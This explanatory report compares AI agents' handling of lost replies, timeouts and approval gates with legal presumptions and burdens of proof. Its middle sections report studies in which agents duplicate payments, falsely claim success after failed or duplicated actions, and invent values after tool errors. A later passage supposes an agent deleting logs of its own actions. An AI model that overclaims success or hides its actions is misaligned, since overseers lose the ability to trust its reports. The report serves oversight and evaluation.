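A Model Context Protocol server may mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed and then delete the task, so a task marked "failed" may still have had effects. A task may also keep running after a cancellation request, because the server only has to acknowledge the request.

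The meaning of "failed" has also changed. An earlier design, still documented in the Model Context Protocol software kit for C#, counted a task as failed if its tool returned an error, but the current design counts it as completed. An analyst comparing logs from before and after the change could see a drop in failures even if tools returned errors just as often.

Agent2Agent has a state, "unspecified", for an unknown or indeterminate task, but a task cannot end in that state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists only completed, failed, canceled and rejected as final states. The underlying data format also normally supplies "unspecified" when a programmer leaves the field empty, so a reader cannot tell whether the task's state is unknown or was never entered.

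In the Model Context Protocol, developers can annotate a tool to describe whether it destroys data and whether it is safe to repeat. If the annotations are missing, the destructive setting defaults to true and the idempotent setting to false, so an overseer should presume that the tool may do damage and that a second call may do more. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, many servers provide no annotations, and programs vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Annotations are only hints, since a dishonest server could describe a destructive tool as harmless.

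In the Model Context Protocol schema, a tool whose developer filled in nothing is presumed dangerous before it runs. But once it has run, the call is presumed to have succeeded unless the tool's reply includes a flag showing that an error occurred.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li's study is the largest test of how agents handle this uncertainty. It covers 25,930 runs with nine models, on tasks such as billing customers or announcing a software release. Li made commands fail in 12 different ways and used a hidden ledger of what each service had actually done to count duplicate actions.

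When the network lost only the reply, six stronger models checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. The stronger models duplicated it in 56% of runs when the command was still in progress, and the rate was 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. In that last case the agent sees no error, so only a key sent in advance can help.

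In 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before sending a command again, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a service whose search results lag by a stated time. They counted that lag from the timeout, but they should have counted it from when the command took effect, which they didn't know.

The stronger models duplicated actions more often when they could check whether the action had taken effect (28% to 31%) than when they couldn't (13%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the truth. Real operators know less and are slower, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

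Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, found that software that checks the service before allowing a retry significantly reduces duplicates compared with retrying alone. They tested one model on two tasks. Li found that a similar safeguard raised the share of tasks the weakest model in the comparison did exactly once from 59% to 76%, but made one strong model worse when commands were still in progress. After being told that the safeguard would verify before any retry, the strong model asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

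Changing the services had a much larger effect. When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed commands, and none of those created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

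An agent can still confuse one key with another. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI models a timed-out command, the valid key and one chance to decide what to do. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, used the valid key in all 40 trials. When the researchers added an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. The two larger models made no mistakes under any label.

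Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified separately from whether it worked. They accept a retry only if a valid key protects it, or if the service can confirm that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot complete later. By this standard, an agent that retries blindly has made an error even if the retry works. An overseer who looks only at final results would miss that error until it caused a double payment.

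### When agents report success anyway

The agent's own report is a poor guide to whether any of this has happened. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. The report form had a space for actions with uncertain outcomes, but the agent listed none in 80% of these runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures false success more broadly, meaning a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. It uses AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a database shows what the agent did. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false success made up 75.8% of failures. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

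In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites while agents were using them. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, an agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order, which would have shown that the return had not gone through.

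How often models falsely report success depends heavily on how the failure appears. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that, across six models, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success after a tool failed. For three of those models, the rate reached 85% in scenarios that forced a choice between set answers and was close to zero under neutral instructions. The tasks also differed between scenarios, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

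*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Agents that received an explicit failure signal mostly reported it honestly. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. None of the nine sets of production instructions in the study explained what to do when a tool fails.

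That remedy takes little effort and is worth adopting, but it would not catch most of the duplicates in Li's study. The agent had often checked, found nothing and received a normal confirmation for its second attempt, so it had no failure left to report. An overseer has to look for those duplicates in the service's records.

AI companies have begun to track false claims of completion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models score such claims, and that OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Automatic detection also looks feasible where an overseer has the agent's full list of actions. Advani built a simple classifier from the sequence of the agent's calls, and it ranked a false success above another run about 95% of the time on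 AppWorld tasks it had not seen in training.

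## How does the law decide when evidence or an answer is missing?

Courts have long faced a version of the lost-reply problem. Suppose a customer posts a letter cancelling a contract, the company says it never arrived, and nobody can show what happened to it after it was posted. The court still has to decide for one side. If the customer proves that the letter was posted, the court presumes that it was delivered unless the company produces evidence that it was not.

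### From a posted letter to a delivered one

*The Unfulfillable Promise of One Rule for All Presumptions* (Broun, 1984) defines a true presumption as a rule of law under which proof of one group of facts establishes another fact. For example, a customer proves the basic fact, that she properly addressed, stamped and posted a letter to a company. The presumed fact, that the letter arrived, follows without direct evidence. If the company offers no evidence of its own, a jury that believes she posted the letter has to find that it arrived.

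Judges and legislators also use the word "presumption" for two rules that work differently. One is the permitted inference, which lets the jury draw a conclusion but does not require it to. For example, if a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, most US courts let the jury find negligence from the accident alone. The jury may decline to do so even if the surgeon offers no evidence.

Contrary evidence cannot overturn an irrebuttable rule, or "conclusive presumption". When Broun wrote, North Carolina's workers' compensation law treated a dead worker's widow as wholly dependent on him and did not admit evidence that she had a good income of her own. In Broun's view, a rule like this settles who receives the money and has nothing to do with evidence.

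Claude Code's reviewer has rules that resemble both rebuttable and irrebuttable presumptions. It presumes that certain commands would destroy uncommitted work, but a check can rebut this by showing that there is none. Other blocks stay in place whatever the user writes.

Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor who wrote about presumptions in the 1930s, gave four reasons for creating one. Broadfoot (1993), in *Presumptions Under Arizona Law*, illustrates them:

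- **Probability.** Properly posted letters rarely go astray.
- **Access to evidence.** If several carriers handled a parcel that arrived broken, courts presume that the last one broke it, because the carriers could watch the parcel on its way and the customer could not.
- **Convenience.** Courts presume that two people who died in the same accident died at the same moment. Nothing makes that likely, but someone has to inherit.
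- **Social policy.** Courts presume that a child born during a marriage is a child of that marriage, partly because it is probable and partly for the child's benefit.

The reason for a presumption affects what later readers of the record can infer from a finding based on it. For example, a finding that a letter arrived is decent evidence about its delivery, but a finding of simultaneous death is no evidence of who died first.

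US courts have sometimes required a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed from it. The official notes to the federal evidence rules, in *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*, contrast two railway cases. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a moving train as initial evidence of the railway's negligence, in a case where the train had derailed. In 1929 the Court rejected a Georgia presumption in a case where a train had hit a truck at a crossing, partly because a collision alone does not suggest that anybody was negligent. The drafting committee found the two decisions hard to reconcile and concluded that the requirement survives in criminal cases.

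### Two burdens of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two risks. One is the burden of production, which requires a party to bring evidence on a point or lose on it. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that party on the evidence. If not, the judge decides the point against that party without sending it to the jury.

The burden of persuasion determines which side loses when the jury has heard all the evidence and remains unconvinced. In an ordinary civil case, the side with this burden has to show that its version is more likely than not, so it loses if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced.

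Suppose the customer has to prove that her cancellation arrived. Once she proves that she posted it, the presumption satisfies her burden of production and places one on the company. Lawyers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what should happen after the manager of the company's mailroom testifies that no letter came.

### Thayer, Morgan and Rule 301

James Bradley Thayer, who taught at Harvard in the late 19th century, thought that a presumption only shifts the burden of production. Once the company brings enough evidence for a jury to find that the letter never arrived, the presumption vanishes and the customer must persuade the jury in the ordinary way. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory.

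Morgan thought this gave presumptions too little force, because the reasons for a presumption still hold after the other side produces a witness. He proposed requiring the company to persuade the jury that the letter did not arrive.

Broadfoot illustrates his concern about Thayer's theory with a Rhode Island case. An employee damaged someone's property while driving his employer's car, and the court presumed that he had been driving with permission and on the employer's business. Only the employer testified otherwise, and neither the judge nor the jury believed him. On a strict reading of Thayer's theory, his testimony would still have ended the presumption and left the property owner without a case.

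Congress chose between these views when it wrote Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975. The drafting committee had proposed Morgan's rule. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise that would have told juries to weigh the presumption as evidence. The Senate rejected both, and Thayer's view became law. The Senate committee quoted the judiciary's rule-makers, who had told the House that presumptions "are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence". California had kept a rule much like the House's for 93 years before repealing it.

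Thompson (1976), in *Presumptions and the New Rules of Evidence in Minnesota*, defends the Senate's choice on practical grounds. If the company disputes both the posting and the arrival, jurors under Morgan's rule must first ask whether the customer has persuaded them that she posted the letter and, if she has, whether the company has persuaded them that it did not arrive. Thompson doubts that many jurors would follow this. He accepts that Thayer's rule, though simpler, can neglect the policy behind a presumption.

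Indiana adopted Thayer's rule but added a sentence under which a presumption "has continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received" (Indiana Rules of Evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*). The state's Supreme Court first interpreted those words after the roof of a Ford Explorer collapsed in a crash and left the driver paralysed. Under an Indiana statute, a product is presumed not to be defective if it met government safety standards, and the trial judge told the jury about this presumption. The driver argued that his evidence had removed the presumption from the case. Writing for the court in *Richard & Gail Schultz v. Ford Motor Company*, Sullivan (2006) held that "continuing effect" allows a judge to tell jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic fact.

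The customer's letter would fare as follows under each rule.

| At the trial | Federal Rule 301 (Thayer) | Indiana | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company brings no evidence about delivery | Jurors who believe she posted the letter must find that it arrived | Same | Same |
| The mailroom manager testifies that no letter came | The presumption vanishes, and the customer must persuade the jury that it arrived | The customer must persuade the jury, and the judge may tell jurors that they can infer arrival from posting | The company must persuade the jury that it did not arrive |
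| The jury finds the evidence evenly balanced | The company wins the point | The company wins the point | The customer wins the point |

Indiana and the federal courts differ less than the wording of their rules suggests, because a federal judge may also tell jurors they can infer that a posted letter arrived, as long as the judge does not call this a presumption. Only Morgan's rule changes which side wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

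States have applied the same presumption differently. When someone with accident insurance dies in circumstances that could be suicide, courts presume an accident. In 1939, Minnesota's Supreme Court decided that this presumption disappears once the insurer brings competent evidence of suicide. Under North Dakota law, which the US Supreme Court applied in 1959, the insurer had to prove suicide.

Broun thinks the search for one rule was a mistake, because presumptions exist for different reasons and need different strengths. In theory, most North Carolina presumptions followed Thayer's rule, but of the 19 that another scholar had listed as likely to arise in civil cases, only three clearly followed it. Eight assigned the burden of persuasion, four only allowed an inference, and the rest had mixed or uncertain effects.

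### When the basic fact is a silence or a gap

In a common version of the presumption of death, the basic fact is that a person has been absent for seven years without word or explanation, and the presumed fact is that the person is dead. Arizona's period was five years when Broadfoot wrote. Direct proof of death may be impossible to find, and the family cannot settle the estate without a decision.

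A relative could rebut this presumption in two ways. The first is to show that the missing man was alive in the sixth year, which contradicts the presumed fact. The second is to show that he announced, before he left, that he would stay away for ten years. That doesn't prove he is alive, but it offers another explanation for his silence. Under Thayer's theory, the announcement is enough to end the presumption, and the jury then weighs the long absence against it. Arizona's statute was stricter because it required proof that the person had been alive during the five years.

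If a party destroys evidence, courts can assume that it would have hurt that party's case, which is called an adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued, and an apprentice there removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial. The judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality unless he did, and to set the damages accordingly.

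Modern US rules are more cautious about electronic records, which people often lose by accident. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. If that party was just careless, the court can remedy the harm to the other side's case but cannot presume what the records contained.

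### Deadlines that end in yes, no or neither

When a public authority leaves a request unanswered, legislation may treat the silence as approval or as refusal. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (2020), call the first a positive fiction and the second a negative fiction. They found no legal system that relies on only one.

Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, a person injured through the negligence of a federal employee, such as a postal van driver, must first bring the claim to the responsible agency. If the agency has not made a final decision after six months, the claimant may either treat the claim as denied and sue or keep waiting. This "deemed denial" prevents an agency from keeping the claimant out of court by failing to act, and it does not mean that anyone has found the claim to be weak.

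Other US deadlines let a company proceed if the government does not act in time. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days, which the authorities can extend by demanding more information. When the period expires, the companies may complete the deal, but the authorities can still challenge it later. Similarly, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. The agency can also halt the trial after it begins. In both cases the law allows the company to proceed by default without presuming that the merger is lawful or the drug is safe.

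European merger law goes further by treating a regulator's silence as approval. The European Commission has 25 working days to examine a merger, and a further 90 if it opens a formal investigation. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio (2020) explain in *Silence of the EU authorities* that if the Commission misses either deadline, the law treats it as having declared the merger compatible with the common market, even though no official made that decision.

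| Request | Deadline | Effect of silence | What silence establishes about the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US injury claim against a federal agency | Six months | Claimant may sue | Nothing |
| EU request for documents, on a second application | 15 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases | Counts as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge | Nothing |
| US merger | Usually 30 days | Companies may proceed | Nothing |
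| US drug trial | 30 days | Trial may begin | Nothing |
| EU merger, first examination | 25 working days | Companies may proceed | Counts as a finding of compatibility |
| EU authorisation of a medicine | Set for each stage | No specified effect, so the applicant waits | Nothing |

Athanasiadou and Eliantonio found a pattern in how EU law treats an authority's silence. Silence tends to mean refusal when the applicant wants the authority to do something, such as hand over a document, because a fictitious approval would not deliver the document. It tends to mean approval when the applicant needs permission to do something, provided that health and the environment are not at risk. For medicines, genetically modified crops and grants of public money, EU law treats silence as neither refusal nor approval.

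An exception in the EU's staff rules shows how much the harm from a wrong refusal can matter. If an EU official makes a request to their employer and hears nothing for four months, the silence normally counts as a refusal. But if the official gives notice that they plan to publish something about the EU's work, silence for 30 working days counts as no objection. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio attribute the difference to freedom of expression.

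The EU's Court of Justice has held that an institution's silence is not an implied refusal unless a law expressly makes it one. The applicant can instead ask the Court to declare the failure to act unlawful, but must first call on the institution to act.

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 made silence generally count as approval for a large class of permits. Under Article 13(4), a business that applies for authorisation to provide a service has it if no answer arrives in time, though countries can make exceptions for overriding reasons of public interest. ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, describes the provision as a way to simplify and speed up administration. Germany had no general rule about silence until 2009, when it introduced approval by silence because of EU law.

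Dragos and colleagues observe, however, that in some countries the exceptions to a general rule on silence have come to outweigh the rule. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent explained*, a guide from a local authority in north-west England, excludes from tacit consent pet shop licences, environmental permits and anything that could affect public safety or health. For the remaining applications, the basic fact is the council's silence plus the applicant's submission of a complete application, with every required document and any fee.

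### What happened when US regulators had to answer

There is little evidence about how approval by silence affects speed and error. Dragos and colleagues describe their comparison of European countries as the first of its kind. The publisher's summary of *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* describes the trend towards such approval as controversial and as meeting resistance in practice. That finding is more about officials' attitudes than about results.

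US chemical law changed its default in June 2016. A manufacturer has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical and wait while the agency reviews it, nominally for 90 days. Before the change, the agency made a formal finding about risk for only about 20% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the other 80% from review. This was a deliberate step rather than pure silence, but it let manufacturers sell those chemicals without an official finding that they were safe. Since the change, no new chemical can go on sale through this process until the agency has made a finding.

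*Is TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* (Belton, 2019) compares chemicals that went into production in May and June of 2014 with those from the same months of 2018. The share that reached production within 100 days of the start of the review fell from 20% to 2%, and the share within 200 days fell from 60% to 41%. The number of chemicals fell from 92 to 61. Average times were roughly similar, so the main change was that fewer chemicals reached production quickly.

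The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the default. The 2016 law also barred the agency from considering costs and required it to examine every reasonably foreseeable use of a chemical. Manufacturers were already submitting fewer chemicals before the law passed, and the agency had to restart many ongoing reviews. Belton's figures also leave out chemicals that were still awaiting a decision or that their makers had abandoned.

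The delays continued after the first two years. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, though they were not a representative sample. The law required EPA to make a decision but could not ensure that the agency had enough staff to make it on time.

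None of these sources measured how many harmful chemicals each system let through. EPA's figures show only what the agency decided. From the change in the law until April 2025, it completed 2,267 cases. It allowed 34% of the chemicals without restrictions, allowed 44% with restrictions and kept 1% off the market, while manufacturers withdrew 21%. The many restrictions could mean that the old system missed real risks, or that the new law requires more caution about the same chemicals.

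A slow review can also do harm, because existing chemicals stay on sale while a possible replacement waits. Six of the manufacturers told GAO that delays gave those older products an advantage. Belton adds that the agency no longer considers whether a new chemical would be safer than the one it might replace. A false block in this system can therefore keep a more dangerous product in use.

### A timed-out agent action as a legal presumption

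Suppose an agent asks to delete the folder of 40,000 files, and the reviewer has not answered when the time runs out. The overseer can presume that nobody gave permission if two basic facts are established, that a complete request reached the reviewer and that the waiting period expired. An approval would rebut the presumption if it named this folder and someone with authority gave it before the deadline. The agent's opinion that the user would surely agree is not enough, because it is not evidence that the user did agree.

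The same basic facts do not support a presumption that the deletion is dangerous, because a reviewer's absence has no rational connection to what the folder contains. Codex's first reviewer gave timed-out requests the maximum risk score. In doing so, it used a presumption in place of evidence, which is the mistake that the Senate had seen in the House's version of Rule 301.

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a claimant can treat an agency's failure to answer in time as a denial and take the claim to court. If an AI agent's timed-out requests are to count as refusals, they could likewise go to a second reviewer, with a note that the first never considered them. Otherwise the agent is refused without the chance to seek a decision elsewhere, which deemed denial was meant to provide.

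The posted letter is a closer model for a lost reply. The agent has sent a $500 payment and heard nothing, so the basic fact is that it sent the payment. Software can prove this if it saved a note beforehand. Presuming that the payment went through is reasonable if the service rarely loses requests. In the earlier example, though, a timed-out payment had only a 60% chance of having gone through, so the presumption is much less well founded than it is for the post. An overseer might still adopt it as a policy because it stops the agent from paying twice.

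The agent can overcome that presumption more easily under Thayer's approach than under Morgan's. Suppose it searches the service's records and finds no payment. Under Thayer's approach, this could be enough to remove the presumption, and the agent would weigh the evidence without it. That is risky, because the payment may still be in progress. Morgan's approach would keep the presumption until the evidence showed that the payment had probably failed.

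Either approach needs a rule about which evidence counts. Liu and colleagues allow a retry without a key only if the service itself confirms the failure, and an overseer could use the same test. An empty search would not meet it, and the agent's own report should not either, because that report is as weak a reason to drop a presumption as the Rhode Island employer's testimony was.

Investigators should apply the caution of Rule 37(e) to missing logs. If an agent deleted log entries about its own actions after being told to keep them, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the entries were unfavourable. If nobody had switched logging on, or the storage service failed to deliver an entry, the gap is not evidence about the agent's conduct. The investigator should therefore record why an entry is missing, if the reason can be found, before inferring anything from its absence.

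### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A court usually settles a dispute about the past between two parties, each of whom has a reason to find evidence and challenge the other's. Shifting the burden of production works because the other side can respond. At an approval gate there may be no other side, because the agent makes the request and the person who might have objected has not answered.

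The gate also has to decide, often within seconds, about something that hasn't happened yet. A letter either arrived or didn't, even if nobody can find out which, but whether deleting a folder would do harm depends partly on who needs the files next month. The legal model therefore suits a lost reply, where the action has either taken effect or not, better than it suits a request still waiting for a decision. Even with a lost reply, the action may still be in progress, which a jury rarely has to consider.

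Deadlines that end in permission also depend on an informed reviewer who could object, which many gates lack. When the Food and Drug Administration lets 30 days pass, trained staff have normally had the application to review and could have ordered a hold, so their silence is some evidence that they saw no reason to. A user who hasn't answered after two minutes is more likely to be away than to have no objection. The drug regulator can also stop a trial after it starts, and a competition authority can challenge a completed merger. An overseer who lets a deletion proceed can reverse it only while the files remain recoverable.

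Courts apply their presumptions to one case at a time and seldom learn whether a letter presumed delivered actually arrived. An approval gate may apply the same presumption thousands of times, and the service often holds records of what took effect. The gate's operators can check a sample of presumed outcomes against those records and drop or reverse a presumption that is wrong more often than right.

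## Who should have to prove what the agent did?

Suppose files disappear from a customer's storage after an agent tidies it. An overseer suspects that the agent deleted files without permission. The operator, the company that runs the agent, replies that the customer approved every deletion. The overseer could reconstruct the events from backups and network records, while the operator could simply produce its logs. If neither provides this evidence, the party with the burden of production loses.

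Courts usually place the burden of proof on the accuser. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) work out when this is cheaper and when the accused should carry the burden instead.

### How the rule follows from what each side would do

Hay and Spier imagine a lawsuit about whether an event happened, such as a careless act by the defendant. They assume that both sides have access to the evidence and know what it shows, and that each would pay to present it if it needed the evidence to win. The court sees either all of the evidence or none of it.

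If the accuser has the burden of proof, the accused never presents evidence. Evidence that the event happened could only hurt the accused, and evidence that it didn't happen is unnecessary, because the accused wins if nobody presents anything. The accuser therefore presents the evidence whenever it shows that the event happened. When it shows the opposite, the accuser saves the money that presenting it would cost.

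If the accused has the burden of proof, the accuser presents nothing, and the accused presents the evidence only when it shows that the event did not happen.

The side that is in the right wins under either arrangement. The burden changes only who pays for evidence, and how often. An accuser with the burden pays when the event happened, and an accused with the burden pays when it didn't. To keep the expected cost down, the court should burden the accuser if:

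*probability that the event happened × accuser's cost of showing it*

is less than

*probability that it did not happen × accused's cost of showing that it did not.*

### A $2,000 reconstruction against a $20 log

Suppose it costs the overseer $2,000 to reconstruct one disputed deletion and the operator $20 to produce the logs. Who should have to prove what the agent did then depends on how many disputed deletions are harmful.

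| Share that is harmful | Expected cost if the overseer has the burden | Expected cost if the operator has the burden | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% × $2,000 = $40 | 98% × $20 = $19.60 | Operator |
| 0.5% | 0.5% × $2,000 = $10 | 99.5% × $20 = $19.90 | Overseer |

In 1,000 disputes at the 2% rate, the overseer would pay for 20 reconstructions, or $40,000, while the operator would pay for 980 sets of logs, or $19,600. The burden shifts to the overseer when the rate falls below about 1%. Each set of logs would still cost a hundredth as much as a reconstruction, but the operator would have to produce logs in so many disputes where nothing wrong had happened that its total would be higher.

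The probability in the rule should reflect whatever the court already knows about the case. Hay and Spier treat a surgical instrument left inside a patient as a strong enough sign of carelessness to put the burden of proof on the surgeon. A failed operation is a weaker sign, because careful surgeons' operations fail too.

An alert can serve the same purpose for an overseer. At the 0.5% rate, the burden would move to the operator after any alert that is more than about twice as likely to follow a harmful deletion as a harmless one. The threshold is often higher in ordinary lawsuits. Hay and Spier calculate that if 90% of people obey the law and the accuser's costs are one and a half times the defendant's, the accuser should keep the burden unless the sign is at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after lawful conduct. They think this helps explain why courts place the burden of proof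 on the accuser for most issues.

### Certainty and silence

Who must bring evidence is a separate question from how certain the court must be. Requiring an accuser to show that something is more than 50% likely does not imply that the accused should win when neither side presents evidence.

Hay and Spier show why this doesn't follow. Suppose both sides have a videotape that settles the matter, and neither disputes that it's authentic. Both expect the accuser to win if nobody plays it. If the court sees no tape, it should conclude that the tape goes against the accused, who would otherwise have played it. The court would reach that conclusion whether it required 1% certainty or 99%.

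An operator's silence can be just as informative. Suppose the operator has a complete log, can produce it for $20, and knows that silence will count against it. If the overseer receives nothing, it has good reason to think the log shows an unauthorised deletion. But an operator that expects to win by default has no reason to spend even $20, so its silence means very little. The overseer therefore has to announce the rule before the dispute, because the meaning of silence depends on which rule the operator expected.

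The argument is strongest when one record settles the question. *Preponderance of Evidence*, an economic model of negligence cases with imperfect evidence, concludes instead that the best assignment of the burden follows from the principle behind the standard of proof, if litigation costs are left out. An overseer with incomplete logs may therefore need to choose the burden and the required certainty together.

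### An overseer who does not know what happened

The accuser in Hay and Spier's model knows what the evidence shows before paying to present it, but an overseer usually doesn't. The $40 in the example assumes the overseer reconstructs only the harmful deletions. If it had to reconstruct every disputed deletion to find them, it would pay the full $2,000 each time. Hay and Spier make a similar comparison for courts that gather their own evidence, as some legal systems require. Such a court pays for the evidence whether or not the event happened.

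This can reverse the answer at the 0.5% rate. Of 1,000 disputed deletions, five are harmful, and the operator would spend $19,900 to clear itself of the other 995. For the same money, the overseer could reconstruct only nine deletions. Putting the burden of proof on the overseer therefore saves money only if it can find the five harmful deletions while reconstructing no more than four harmless ones.

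Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997) extends the model to the decision to accuse someone. If accusers always knew whether their claims were sound, and every dispute went to court, putting the burden of proof on the accused would cost nothing. Nobody would bring an unsound claim, because the accused would disprove it, and an accused facing a sound claim would have no helpful evidence to present. There is again a case for putting the burden on accusers if they are unsure of their claims, or if they hope the accused will pay them to drop the claim.

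Overseers are often unsure whether a deletion was harmful, and if asking is free but each answer costs the operator $20, they may question every deletion. The share of questioned deletions that are harmful will then fall until the burden should no longer be on the operator. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, defends the usual burden on accusers for a related reason. It discourages people from bringing cases that are not worth hearing, such as a $100,000 hearing that establishes a debt of $1. If overseers give a specific reason for each demand, they can avoid some needless questions while leaving the burden on the operator.

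### Producing the log and losing the argument

The operator's easy access to the logs is a reason to make it produce them, but a poor reason to make it lose if they turn out to be inconclusive. Stein (1996), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, makes this argument against Jody Kraus, a law professor who had proposed that buyers should have to prove whether delivered goods matched the contract, because buyers have the goods. Stein relies on Thayer's 1890 point that once a party has produced its evidence, everyone can examine it, and the party loses the advantage of having held it.

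This objection doesn't defeat Hay and Spier's rule, because they use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production. But it does limit how an overseer can use the rule. Suppose the operator produces a genuine log, which shows that the agent deleted a folder after the customer wrote "clear out the old stuff". Reviewers split evenly on whether those words covered that folder. The operator has now done all that its $20 cost could justify asking of it. Who should lose depends on which mistake would be worse, not on who owns the log.

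Stein also doubts that a burden of persuasion would lead parties to reveal more evidence. A party with damaging evidence is certain to lose if it reveals it, but only risks losing if it hides it. Honest parties may also withhold evidence if they fear that every ambiguity will count against them. An operator with this fear might be tempted to submit a tidy summary instead of a messy but complete log.

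He repeats the legal scholar Vaughn Ball's warning against counting the same probability twice. Suppose an overseer knows that 98% of disputed deletions are harmless and, after combining this with what the log shows, puts the chance that this deletion was harmless at 50%. If it then decides for the operator because most deletions are harmless, it has used the 98% twice. Hay and Spier's rule avoids this because it uses the probability to decide who should bring evidence, before anyone has weighed that evidence.

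Stein would leave the burden of persuasion with the claimant in ordinary lawsuits. His calculation assumes that wrongly losing the case is equally bad for either side, which may not be true when an agent has deleted something that nobody can restore.

### How the burden affects behaviour

The burden of proof can also affect how carefully an operator runs its agent before any dispute arises. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the first party the strongest incentive to behave well. He calls this counterintuitive but notes that the law often works this way. For example, accident victims have to prove that the defendant was careless, and a defendant who blames the victim usually has to prove that the victim was careless.

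Applied to agents, this would make the overseer prove misconduct even though the operator has the logs. A simple example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose an operator pays a $1,000 penalty for a harmful deletion. If the operator has the burden of proof, it also pays $20 to clear itself after a harmless deletion, so avoiding harm saves it $980. If the overseer has the burden, a harmless deletion costs the operator nothing, so avoiding harm saves it the full $1,000 and it has slightly more reason to be careful.

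The difference is only 2% when the logs cost $20, but it would be 50% if a defence cost $500. The calculation also assumes that the overseer always proves its case when it is right. If the overseer could prove only half of the harmful deletions, the expected penalty would fall to $500. The operator would then have a stronger reason to take care if it had the burden of proof.

Hay and Spier reach a third conclusion, that the burden of proof does not affect how much care people take if both sides know the evidence, proof is cheap, and the law demands an efficient level of care. The incentive argument for putting the burden on the overseer is therefore fairly weak where logs are cheap and reconstructions often fail. It is stronger for a small operator that would need an outside expert to interpret its logs.

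### When one side controls the logs, or neither can get them

An operator that bears the burden of proof and controls the logs can choose what to show. Hay and Spier assume that if one side presents the evidence selectively, the other will supply the rest. An overseer without its own copy of the logs can't do that. A log is much better evidence if the software records each action as it happens in storage that neither the agent nor the operator can edit.

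If the overseer has the burden of proof and the operator controls the logs, the overseer must first obtain them. Courts let each side demand the other's documents, a process called discovery, but this costs money too. Hay and Spier note that an accuser will not believe a defendant who says a file contains nothing useful, and may search it anyway. They count that search as part of the accuser's cost of proof. The operator also has an incentive to record as little as possible, because the overseer can't demand logs that were never made.

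Sometimes the party with the burden of proof cannot obtain the evidence. For example, an operator's agent may have acted through an outside payment service that refuses to share its records. The operator's failure to produce those records is then not evidence of what the agent did, and the burden of proof only determines who bears the loss. The overseer should either obtain the records itself or stop drawing conclusions from the operator's failure to provide them.

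### The Post Office Horizon convictions

English criminal law shows what can happen when the burden falls on people who cannot get the evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the contents.

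The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted this rule removed. The Law Gazette reports that prosecutions could fail only because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements. The Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

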